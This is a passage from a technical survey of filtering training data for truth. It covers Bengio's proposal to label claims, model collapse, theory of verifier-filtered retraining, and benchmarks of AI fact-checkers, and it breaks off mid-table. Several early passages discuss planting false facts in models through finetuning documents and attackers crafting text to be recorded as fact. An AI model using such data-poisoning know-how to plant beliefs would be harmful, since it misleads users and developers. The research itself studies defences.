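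The researchers also began each document with a short fixed tag, which they didn't train the model to predict. Models trained this way brought up the false fact less often in unrelated conversations, but believed it about as strongly. This shows that a consistent marker can change when a model mentions a claim while hardly affecting whether the model accepts it. It doesn't test Bengio's two forms, because the tag carried no information about truth.

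### Whether labels from the start would work better

Defenders of labelling can reply that the warnings came too late, because Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model that had already learned from a vast amount of unlabelled text. In Bengio's design, every record has one of the two forms from the first step of training, and he and his colleagues rule out starting from an ordinary pretrained model.

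The training objective differs too. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next word. The documents still stated the false fact in plain sentences below each warning, and those sentences are easier to predict once the model has stored the document's content, despite the warning. Bengio's predictor would instead have to assign a probability to "X is true" separately from the record that someone said X.

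Nobody appears to have tested this reply. A fair test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, including the same planted false claims, but use the two forms for only one of them, then compare their answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that takes less compute: finetuning an existing model with the new objective and labelled data. It would be encouraging if that worked, but a failure would leave open whether labels work when they are used from the start of training.

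Some informal evidence suggests that the wording of a label matters. *gabeorosan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports finetuning tests prompted by *Negation Neglect*, a later paper on the same problem. The models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false, but attributing the text to a known fiction author or adding a credible expert's denial significantly lowered their belief in it. Both labels hint at falsehood far more strongly than the neutral "source S asserted X", but the results suggest that attribution can work where a bare denial fails.

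### Deciding what may be written as fact

Bengio's pipeline still has one classification task, deciding which records get the factual form. This should be easier than judging truth, because it depends mainly on where a statement came from. A developer can rerun a program or put a formal proof through a proof checker. Measurements are harder to check, since a web page usually contains only someone's report of a measurement, and the report may contain a typo or invented data.

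Writing a false claim as fact does much more harm than storing a true measurement as a claim. If the pipeline stores a true measurement as a claim, the predictor can still infer that it is probably true. If the pipeline writes a false claim as fact, the predictor has to give it a posterior probability of exactly 1, which no contrary evidence can lower. When an ordinary filter accepts a false claim, other pages can still outweigh it in training. The false-acceptance rate for the factual form therefore has to be far lower than an ordinary filter's, but a high false-rejection rate is tolerable.

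Bengio and colleagues expect labelling errors to be rare, and recommend checking suspicious records and abstaining more often where safety is at stake. But they don't always separate verified facts from communication acts consistently. Their definition of a verified fact covers measurements, computations and proofs, and they class scientific theories as communication acts. Yet their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", a conclusion that astronomers drew from many measurements.

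The line may be looser still in a first prototype. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested having language models produce the verified facts, with some human oversight, and keeping to statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio called this outline the plan. A language model that picks out facts for training is a truth filter, and this one would accept claims largely by consensus.

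After Bengio's talk, a listener pointed out that an attacker could also write text designed to get the factual form. Bengio answered that the pipeline would use that form only for data known to be true, and that developers would have to secure the collection process so that text recorded as coming from a page did come from it. Securing collection protects the record of who said what, but it doesn't help if the pipeline mistakes a false report for a measurement. The formal argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data.

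The choice between labelling a claim and recording it as fact also determines whether errors can build up when models train on earlier models' output. If developers add a model's output to the next dataset as "model M stated X", the next model can discount it like any other repeated claim. If they write the model's confident answers as facts, the next model must treat any error among them as certain.

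A very strict rule would avoid most of these errors but leave the model few facts to learn from. Bengio acknowledges that the factual form would have little training data of its own, which is one reason for making "X is true" a compulsory explanation. A stricter rule also makes the design depend more on the untested assumption that the factual form keeps its meaning in fields without verified facts.

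## The case for checks from outside the loop

Bengio's pipeline writes a statement as fact only if somebody measured, computed or proved it. The third position, similarly, is that without new evidence from outside, repeated filtering and retraining can't teach a model more about truth than its filter can already detect.

Suppose two worlds have the same web pages and the same filter. A certain alloy melts at 900°C in one world and at 950°C in the other, but every page in both worlds gives 900°C because all the writers copied one old handbook. The filter gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so the next model trains on the same text, becomes the next filter and gives the same verdicts again. After any number of rounds the models are still identical, though they are right about the alloy in one world and wrong in the other. To find out which world they are in, somebody has to melt the alloy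 and measure the temperature.

This argument applies only narrowly, because what people write on the web usually does depend on what is true. They write about things they have seen, and new pages bring new evidence. The remaining question is how far a loop can get with the evidence it has, which researchers have answered for some simple statistical models.

### Model collapse

Much of this work began with *model collapse*, a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on data that earlier models generated. A model that learns from a limited sample makes some errors, and the next model learns those errors and adds its own. There is no agreed definition, but Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, use the term whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated it. The problem affects web text because crawls now contain a lot of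 generated writing that developers can't reliably separate from the rest. Remedies include keeping human data in the mix, letting the dataset grow with each round, and filtering, which means generating data, throwing out the bad examples and training on what is left.

### How many wrong labels a filter can let through

Feng and colleagues study filtering in a classification task, where every example has one of two labels. A model assigns the labels and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A verifier then keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, and a new classifier trains on the labels it keeps. In the terms used for truth filters, φ is 1 − *r* and ψ is *a*. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether *p* is below the threshold

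*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ) = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *a*).

Below the threshold, the new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every example, but above it, the two always give opposite answers.

The switch is abrupt because there are only two labels. A wrong label pushes the classifier in exactly the opposite direction to a correct one, so whichever kind is more common determines what it learns. Rearranging the formula shows that *p* is below *p*\* exactly when contamination is below one half. Without a filter, the threshold is therefore 50%. A filter with both error rates at 10% raises it to 90%, and one with *a* = 55% and *r* = 5% raises it to 63%. Any filter with Youden's *J* above zero raises the threshold above 50%.

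The theorem covers a classifier that learns one rule from all its examples, whereas the web contains many separate facts, so these figures are less reassuring for a web filter than they look. If a model learns the majority version on each topic separately, errors that cluster by topic matter here too. Suppose 60% of the claims about one vaccine are false, and the filter accepts all of these and 90% of the true ones. The threshold for that topic is 0.9/1.9, or 47% false claims, so a model would learn the false version, even if the same filter could handle 90% false claims on other topics.

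Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on tasks with more than two possible answers. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which a computer can calculate exactly. After 200,000 training examples, it came within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of matrices. When it produced several candidates, it often failed to pick out a good one. With 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

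The researchers then trained new models on its answers. Training on even 10 million unverified answers produced a worse model than the original, while training on those accepted by a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried verifiers that kept all the right answers and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the original at a *p*\* of about 0.65, when the verifier still accepted just over half of the wrong answers. About two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong at that point, which is more than the two-label theorem allows, probably because a prediction can miss the 1% mark and still be nearly right.

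Their other experiment used news summaries. The researchers finetuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, used it to summarise all the articles, and compared ways of selecting which of its summaries to train on. Training on the eighth of its summaries that best matched the professional ones produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Using Llama 2 itself worked better and produced a model that beat the original.

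Feng and colleagues attribute that last result, which seems to favour self-cleaning, to new information from the articles. Llama 2 had not seen most of them in finetuning. The Llama 3 result is a reason not to pick a filter for its general ability, since what matters is how often it accepts right and wrong answers on the text it has to judge.

### Where repeated filtering ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, follow the loop over many rounds. They use linear regression, which predicts a number *y* from inputs *x*:

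*y* = *x* · θ\* + noise,

where θ\* is a list of true but unknown coefficients. A small set of real data gives a first estimate of θ\*. The model generates new examples from this estimate, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate comes only from the accepted examples.

The verifier relies on its own estimate θ_c, which the paper calls its *knowledge center*, and a radius *R* around it that is large enough to include the truth. It accepts an example if

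|*y* − *x* · θ_c| ≤ *R*‖*x*‖ + σ_c,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input vector and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ\*. A smaller *R* makes it stricter.

In the simplest case there is one coefficient and *x* is always 1, so each example is a noisy reading of a single number. Suppose the true number is 100, the verifier's center is 103, and it accepts readings within 7 of that, from 96 to 110. Readings have a standard deviation of 5, and each round generates so many that chance doesn't affect the results. A developer whose real data gave a first estimate of 96 generates readings around 96. The verifier rejects the lower half, and the accepted readings average 99.9. For another developer, whose first estimate is 104, the accepted readings average 103.5.

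The two estimates were 8 apart and are now only 3.6 apart, but their average has moved from 100 to 101.7. Filtering has reduced the variance, the scatter that comes from having little real data, and added bias. It helps here because the average squared error falls from 16 to about 6. Yi and colleagues prove more generally that, for one round and with enough generated examples, filtering helps when the variance it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds. It therefore helps most when real data are scarce and the verifier is nearly right.

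Over further rounds, the verifier's bias dominates. The table shows results for the developer who started at 96, using either the same verifier or a stricter one with the same center.

| Round | Accepts within 7 of 103 | Accepts within 5 of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 101.1 |
| 2 | 101.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 102.8 |
| Limit | 103 | 103 |

With the looser verifier, the estimate is almost exactly right after one round and then gets steadily worse. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the method works.

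A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up, because the estimate stops moving only when the accepted readings have the same average as the generated ones. That happens at 103, where the verifier rejects as many low readings as high ones. When the estimate is below 103, the verifier rejects more low readings than high ones, which pushes the average up, and when the estimate is above 103, the reverse happens. A stricter verifier accepts a narrower range and rejects more readings, which makes each step larger, but the range is still centered on 103.

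The general theorem says that after *k* rounds

average of ‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ κ^(2*k*) × average of ‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks towards zero, and so does the noise if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate therefore converges to the verifier's center, which is the truth only if the verifier has no bias.

Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or got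 worse. The improvement came from the real images used to train the verifier but not the generator.

A web filter is in a better position than this theorem suggests, because it receives human text in every round, while Yi's loop uses real data only at the start. Suppose the filter in the example received fresh real readings each round, scattered around 100. The accepted readings would average 101.5 each time instead of drifting to 103. If each new estimate also became the centre of the next filter, the following averages would be 100.8 and 100.4, approaching the true value. This illustrates the self-cleaning argument, and it works because the readings are centred on the right number. If most of them came from thermometers with the same fault and were centred on 104, the same loop would approach 104.

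### What a perfect verifier can't fix

In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026), Sheen and Zhou analysed linear regression with an unbiased verifier, which accepts a generated answer if it is within a tolerance δ of the true value. The result depends on how δ compares with the random noise σ that the model adds to its answers and with the model's typical error *e* from its original training. There are four regimes, given here for the case where retraining updates every coefficient.

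| Regime | Sizes | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loose checking | *e* < δ | Reduces the original error if σ is well above δ |
| Tight checking, noise dominates | δ < *e* < σ | Reduces the original error most reliably |
| Tight checking, original error dominates | δ < σ < *e* | Reduces the original error, but fewer and less varied examples pass, which adds sampling error |
| Little noise | σ < δ < *e* | Leaves the original error about as large as before |

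When the tolerance δ is small compared with σ, the share of the original error that remains after one round is roughly proportional to (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ makes it about sixteen times smaller. Each further round shrinks the error by a similar factor, until only sampling error is left.

The last row of the table matters most for self-training. A model with little noise gives nearly the same answer every time, so the verifier passes mainly questions the model already answers well, and the accepted examples contain almost nothing about its mistakes. Some noise helps because it sometimes produces a better answer than the model's usual one, which the verifier can then select. Too much noise makes the accepted data less useful.

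Stricter checking can also increase the error. If retraining updates only some of the coefficients, the error can fall at first as the tolerance δ shrinks, then rise because too few examples pass. Sheen and Zhou also found the lowest error at an intermediate tolerance on real data, using a linear model to predict how similar people would judge two sentences to be. The human scores were noisy, which may explain part of that result.

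The analysis uses a verifier that compares every answer with the truth, so it describes how fast a loop can absorb outside evidence but not where that evidence comes from. It also points to a limit on any truth filter, which can't accept a true claim unless some page makes it.

### What a limited number of outside checks can do

Experiments on math problems suggest that a loop can do well with far less than a full answer key. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 7,500 problems without showing them the answers. For each problem, the model being trained wrote eight solutions, and the most common answer became the candidate. An automated system then translated the problem and candidate into formal language and looked for a proof that the proof-checking program Lean would accept. If it found one, training rewarded the solutions that gave the candidate answer.

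A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with this proof gate and 35.56 when rewarded using the true answers. It averaged 32.64 when rewarded for the most common answer without requiring a proof. A Llama model scored 31.85 with the gate and 31.53 with true answers, and a larger Qwen model scored 43.90 with each.

About 15.5% of the answers the gate accepted were wrong, compared with 24.1% for a language model acting as judge, and the gate rejected 12% of the right answers. Most of the errors arise before Lean checks the proof. As Gupta and Joshi explain, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

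Chen and colleagues also varied what happens when no proof is found, which is similar to choosing how a filter treats unverifiable claims. Their own method slightly penalises the most common answer and divides small rewards and penalties among the others. The small Qwen model scored 35.40 with this method and 33.48 with no reward in these cases. It scored 28.26 when the most common answer was rewarded anyway, which they take as evidence that unproved agreement is harmful. But by their own formula, that version rewards the most common answer whether or not a proof exists, exactly as the version that scored 32.64 does. The gap between those two scores probably reflects variation between training runs or some unstated difference in set-up. If so, a difference of 0.16 points between the gate and the true answers means very little, though the pattern across three models still favours the gate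 over simple agreement.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked what a developer gains by buying the true answers to only 20% of the problems. For the rest, the model's most common answer served as the label. Training on such labels alone tends to collapse, because wrong answers reinforce themselves. These are average scores on six math benchmarks for Qwen models of three sizes:

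| Parameters | No true answers | 20%, chosen at random | 20%, targeted | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| 4 billion | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| 8 billion | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen questions made almost no difference and didn't prevent collapse, but obtaining them for targeted questions did prevent it. To choose the targets, the researchers trained two small classifiers on the true answers they already had. One predicts whether the model's most common answer is right. For answers that look doubtful, the other predicts how much a correction would change the training signal. The method obtains the true answer where that change would be largest, keeps the model's answers that look reliable and discards the remaining doubtful ones.

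Discarding the model's own labels accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers used the true answers to choose the best 20% to buy but kept all the model's labels for the rest, the middle-sized model scored 34.95, compared with 37.07 for the full method. Buying answers at random also worked better when they trained only on the bought answers. Outside checks evidently do little good if the unchecked errors stay in the training data.

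### Claims without a cheap check

One objection is that math problems are a special case. A program can check a proof or a calculation in seconds, but finding out whether a drug works takes a clinical trial, and confirming that a politician said something may take an archive search or a phone call. The amount of text adds to the difficulty, since a crawl of a billion pages with 20 claims each contains 20 billion claims. If people investigated one in a thousand for ten minutes each, they would need about 1,700 person-years of work.

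One reply is that the same claims recur across the web. One investigation of a popular rumour can settle thousands of copies, provided that the filter recognises them in different words. Checks are therefore most useful against the most frequent errors, which probably also do the most damage in training. Reusing a check in this way doesn't help with the many false claims that appear on only a few pages.

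Wang's results suggest another reply, which is to concentrate the checks where the filter is likely to be wrong. Those places can be hard to find. Wang's classifiers use signals such as the model's internal activations and how much its answers disagree with each other. A falsehood repeated across the web may produce confident agreement, so these signals would not mark it as doubtful. Some random checks are therefore needed to find the errors that targeting misses, even though random checks did little to improve training directly.

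Outside evidence can also help without being decisive. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25 to 39% of the answers accepted by a tool-based verifier were right. Using the verifier's verdicts to weight votes still beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse. Similarly, a filter with weak evidence against a web claim could give the page less weight in training instead of deleting it.

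A web search is the easiest way to find evidence for most claims, but it is only partly an outside check. A retrieved page adds evidence if its author had independent access to the facts, but not if the author copied the claim from the same source, as with the alloy in the old handbook, or if a model in the loop wrote the page. For example, a filter built on Grok that retrieved a Grokipedia article would be checking Grok's output against text that Grok wrote.

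## How accurately AI systems judge claims found on the web

People can check only a tiny part of the web, so the filter has to judge nearly everything else on its own. Researchers measure how accurately AI systems do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims with known answers. Scores range from about a third to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from the kind of claim and the evidence available rather than from the AI system.

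### Checking a claim against a supplied document

In the simplest kind of test, the system receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for this task, combines 11 datasets and contains 29,320 test claims. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote when summarising news and meetings or answering questions. People judged whether the matching document supported each claim.

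The leaderboard ranks systems by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. If we treat unsupported claims as false for now, these shares are 1 − *r* and 1 − *a*, and Youden's *J* is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a *J* of 0.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *GauntletScore*. Their company sells the system they tested. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and asks two cheap commercial models questions about them. Unless both confidently find the claim supported, it also consults a general-purpose frontier model, which the paper doesn't name. A fixed formula combines the answers, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

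Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before testing it, and ran the test only once, in November 2026. The system scored 79.5%, level with the best published system. These are the error rates for GauntletScore and for each of its models working alone, averaged over the 11 datasets. The frontier model's figures come from a sample of 2,992 claims.

| System | Unsupported claims accepted (*a*) | Supported claims rejected (*r*) | *J* |
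|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 22.8% | 18.1% | 0.59 |
| First cheap model | 33.4% | 10.9% | 0.56 |
| Second cheap model | 33.7% | 11.6% | 0.55 |
| Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 0.59 |

The cheap models accepted a third of the unsupported claims. The frontier model accepted fewer unsupported claims, but also fewer supported ones. Combining the three didn't clearly improve on the frontier model alone. GauntletScore led by 0.37 points on the sample, which could easily be chance. All four systems did much worse than the filter in the earlier worked example, which had error rates of 10% and a *J* of 0.80.

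Accuracy varies far more between datasets than between systems. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 90.6% on REVEAL, whose claims are steps in a model's reasoning, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. On ExpertQA it accepted 40% of the unsupported claims and rejected 40% of the supported ones, so its verdicts carried little information. The six leading published systems all scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, and such uniformly low scores may partly reflect problems with the human labels.

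News summaries are hard to judge for a different reason. In the AggreFact-CNN dataset, the system compares a full article with a summary of several sentences that is usually right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. Of the 57 unsupported summaries, the first cheap model accepted 36 and GauntletScore accepted 24. GauntletScore also got 15 claims right that the cheap model got wrong, and reading the summary one sentence at a time helped in eight of those cases. This is some evidence for splitting web pages into single claims before judging them. But on WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness led GauntletScore to reject 29% of the supported claims, often because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

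A developer with more text than a model needs could use only the most confident verdicts. Both cheap models confidently judged 5,911 claims to be supported, and 98.7% of those shared verdicts were right. A filter that accepted only these claims would have let through 74 of the 6,488 unsupported claims, or 1.1%, and discarded about three quarters of the supported ones. The accepted claims would probably be those that restate their source most plainly, so a model trained on them might miss a lot.

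All of these leaderboard scores may be somewhat too high, because the test labels are public and any of the models could have been trained on them.

### Larger models and extra roles

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and tested whether a bigger model, or several models that check one another, would reduce these errors.

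The models judged 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, annotators had written the questions a checker would need to settle and the answers they found on the web. The models received these answers mixed with similar passages about other claims, and could not search for more. They chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, and 45 in each of the other two categories.

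The last two rows of the table show the smallest model, Qwen 9B, used in more elaborate ways. In the vote, it read the evidence five times in different orders, and the final verdict was the majority one. In the "Tribunal", two roles proposed quotations for and against the claim, and an auditor judged what each quotation established without knowing which side had proposed it. Ordinary code checked the quotations and worked out the verdict.

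| Judge | Right, of 300 | Supported claims recognised, of 105 | Refuted claims recognised, of 105 | Right when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 75% |
| Qwen 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 81% |
| Gemma 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 76% |
| Nemotron 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 72% |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 74 | 83 | 77% |
| Qwen 9B, Tribunal | 164 | 69 | 61 | 78% |

Qwen 9B, the smallest model, scored best of the four single judges because it decided more often. It answered "not enough information" on 93 claims, compared with 151 for Qwen 27B. When Qwen 27B did decide, it was right slightly more often than Qwen 9B.

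Whether that makes Qwen 27B a worse filter depends on what the developer does with undecided claims. If the developer keeps only claims the model labels as supported, Qwen 27B throws away 58% of the claims that are actually supported, and Qwen 9B throws away 31%. If the developer keeps undecided claims too, Qwen 27B throws away less true text, but more false claims may get through. The comparison doesn't show that larger models are worse in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and ran compressed versions of all four models on one machine.

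The Tribunal alone did worse than a single reading because it abstained on almost half of the claims. It was more useful as a second opinion. When it overrode Qwen 9B's verdict only on the claims it decided, the combination got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote, which had a similar cost. Using a larger auditor, or one from another company, didn't make the Tribunal's decisions more reliable.

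The vote also gives a rough idea of how much of the error is random. Qwen 9B's five readings differed only in the order of the passages, yet they disagreed on 100 of the 300 claims. The majority verdict was right on only 10 more claims than the single reading, and was still wrong on 104. Most of the mistakes therefore recur when the same model rereads the same evidence, which suggests they are systematic.

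### Why support by a document is not truth

A truth filter with a perfect score on LLM-AggreFact could still accept false claims and reject true ones. In the earlier alloy example, every page gives the wrong melting point, so a perfect document checker would accept it and reject the right one.

A filter that checks claims against web search results is subject to errors from both the search and the checker. Suppose the search returns a page repeating the falsehood for one false claim in ten, and nothing relevant for one true claim in five. Even with a perfect checker, the filter then has a false-acceptance rate of 10%, and a false-rejection rate of 20% if it drops claims without evidence.

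A model's verdict on a claim may not come from the document it was given. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge a claim and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, over several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". Off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict instead, and cited either an irrelevant sentence or nothing. In one example, a model still gave a verdict on the claim that Queen is a British rock band from London after the supporting sentence was deleted.

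Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they are given. Some of the persistence may be legitimate, since a passage can contain a second sentence that supports the same claim. How much models rely on their training also seems to depend on the material. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed all the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their judges and Tribunals gave a decided verdict on only 7 to 14% of the claims. Models can probably judge claims about well-known facts, like the origin of Queen, from memory more easily than claims about a politician's remark.

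Answering from memory can raise a benchmark score, because a model's memory of famous subjects is mostly right. But it is a weakness in a self-training loop, because a filter that has already learned a common falsehood may accept it even when the search has found a good page that contradicts it. Training can reduce this problem. Deng and colleagues trained models on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, where the correct answer without evidence was always "not enough information". These models relied more on the evidence than models with ordinary training did.

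### Claims the system has to investigate

A filter for web text has to find its own evidence, which adds a source of error that LLM-AggreFact doesn't measure. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) traces research on this task back to FEVER, a 2018 dataset that pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia. The system has to find the right sentences and determine whether they support or refute the claim. FEVER made the task measurable, but its claims are short statements about encyclopedia subjects and are judged against Wikipedia.

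AVeriTeC is closer to a web filter's task, because people made the claims in public and the evidence is scattered over the web. The first system tested on it almost never recognised conflicting evidence, even when given the annotators' own answers. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second public competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting evidence or on claims without enough evidence.

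Pavlíček and colleagues also tested Qwen 9B on archived web pages retrieved by a search. On two sets of 100 AVeriTeC claims, it got 50 and 39 right. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 and 60 right, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false. On the fixed evidence, the same model got 62% right, while a constant answer would have got only 35%. The fixed-evidence and search tests used different samples, so the drop, though large, doesn't cleanly measure how much searching reduces accuracy. Asking the model eight times or letting it search once more didn't help.

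#### Claims about large databases

Theologitis and colleagues tested claims that a system can settle only by calculation. They ran queries on 80 real databases, on subjects such as schools, crime and health, and had OpenAI's gpt-5 write claims from the exact results. Three smaller models from other companies then discarded about 14% of the claims as faulty. One true claim lists the five California cities with the lowest school enrolment. A model checking a claim has only the database as evidence. The databases average 4.6 million records, far too many for a model to read, so it has to write queries and interpret the results.

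The test used about 1,000 claims. A third were true, a third were false and a third had no answer in the database. Guessing would score 33%, and 17 of the 30 models tested scored below 55%. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did best, with 82.7%. Without access to the database, it scored 36.7%, so it can't have been relying on memory. All 30 models date from 2024 or 2025, and none was its maker's most capable, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably do considerably better.

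The kinds of error are at least as interesting as the scores. For gpt-5-mini:

- It labelled 95.2% of the false claims as false, so it accepted at most 4.8% of them.
- It labelled only 75.4% of the true claims as true. It almost never chose "not enough information" for the rest, so it called about a quarter of the true claims false.
- It gave a true-or-false verdict on 22% of the claims that had no answer.

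Excluding the unanswerable claims, that gives a *J* of at least 0.71, better than any system in the LLM-AggreFact table. As a filter, gpt-5-mini would keep contamination low but lose a lot of good text. Many of the smaller open models failed in the opposite way. Qwen3 8B correctly recognised 94% of the unanswerable claims, but it also called so many other claims unanswerable that it identified only 31% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones.

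#### False articles that are mostly true

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how hard it is to check misinformation that language models write. Seven models wrote false or misleading articles on 60 topics, some from scratch and some by rewriting a factual article. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles with web search.

The figures for this checker give only a rough idea of its behaviour, because the researchers didn't score it against an answer key. It found support for about 96% of the claims in the original factual articles, which suggests that it rarely rejects true claims in news. In the misleading rewrites, it still found support for between 25% and 83% of the claims, depending on how the researchers had prompted the writing model. Those verdicts may be correct, because a misleading article can consist mostly of true sentences. A filter that judges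 a page by the share of its claims that check out could therefore pass a page whose main point is false.

Checking an article cost 17.9 US cents on average, about 12 times as much as writing it. Web searches made up nearly two thirds of the cost. At that price, checking a billion pages would cost about $180 million. A developer would have to use cheaper checks on most pages, and those may be much less accurate.

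#### Scoring a page without looking anything up

TrueGL, a model with a billion parameters trained by Chandra and colleagues, needs very little compute to check a web page. It reads the page's text and gives it a reliability score between 0.1 and 1, without retrieving any evidence. The training labels started from the outlet's reputation, but few outlets had low scores, so the researchers damaged some of the articles and lowered their labels to match. Changing or deleting the numbers in an article halved its label, and replacing words with their opposites cut the label by 60%. Reducing words to their stems, which leaves the facts alone but makes the text hard to read, cut it by 38%.

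On a held-out set with labels of the same kind, TrueGL's average error was 0.09, and it never confused the least reliable group of texts with the most reliable. These results show that it can predict the labels, but they don't show that it can tell whether a claim is true.

Tests on claims whose truth was determined independently are more informative. Chandra and colleagues counted any TrueGL score of 0.5 or more as "reliable" and found an accuracy of 82% on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 78% on PolitiFact, 71% on LIAR (an older collection of political claims) and 75% on FEVER. They don't report separately how often TrueGL accepted false claims and how often it rejected true ones. On FEVER, a simple scorer based on features such as names, numbers, hedging words and readability reached 72%. TrueGL's three-point advantage is therefore little evidence that it knows facts, and a carefully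 written false page could probably get a high score.

### What chatbots told people in 2026

Benchmarks can lag behind the AI systems that people use. Several news and fact-checking organisations tested current chatbots directly in 2026.

The most favourable result comes from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They asked chatbots and search engines about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

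This is encouraging for a truth filter, because state propaganda is written to be believed and repeated. But NewsGuard could already identify these falsehoods, so debunkings may well have been online already. Every query also started from a false narrative, so the test didn't measure how often chatbots reject true claims. A chatbot that was suspicious of every claim about foreign affairs would have done well. The search summaries did worse, which may also be a risk for filters that rely on a quick search, since the accuracy of a summary of a few highly ranked pages is limited by the accuracy of those pages.

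The British charity Full Fact (2026) had a less favourable result two days earlier. It asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. Several models repeated misinformation before the charity published its fact checks, when there may have been no good evidence to find, and some still did so afterwards, when a correction existed. A filter working on a fresh crawl would meet many claims of this kind, and the false version usually appears before the correction.

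Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark, covers ordinary questions rather than hoaxes. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

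Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. When chatbots made mistakes, they tended to give outdated rules or figures as current, or to describe rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A filter that made the same mistakes would accept old pages about benefits or voting that were correct when written. It might also reject a correct page about Scotland because the rule in England is different. These errors would be systematic, recurring whenever a rule has changed or varies by place.

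Full Fact also found that some answers changed from one day to the next. A handful were clearly inconsistent, including those of a model that stopped giving a coherent answer at all. If a filter's verdicts vary like this, two copies of the same claim can get different verdicts on different days. Repeating the check can catch some of these errors, though the vote of five in the AVeriTeC experiment suggests the gain would be small.

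### When the evidence runs out

Most of these tests use claims that somebody has already investigated or that can be settled with the evidence provided. The audit of LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that a language model wrote from memory, examines claims about subjects that few people write about. Saeed and Razniewski had the model, gpt-5-mini, write first about the engineer Vannevar Bush and then about the subjects that each article linked to. The subjects became more obscure as the model moved further from Bush.

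A smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, then checked a sample of the claims against evidence. To keep the article from influencing its own check, the system searched for evidence using only the name of the subject. These are the results at three distances from Bush:

| Links from the start | Subjects covered by Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
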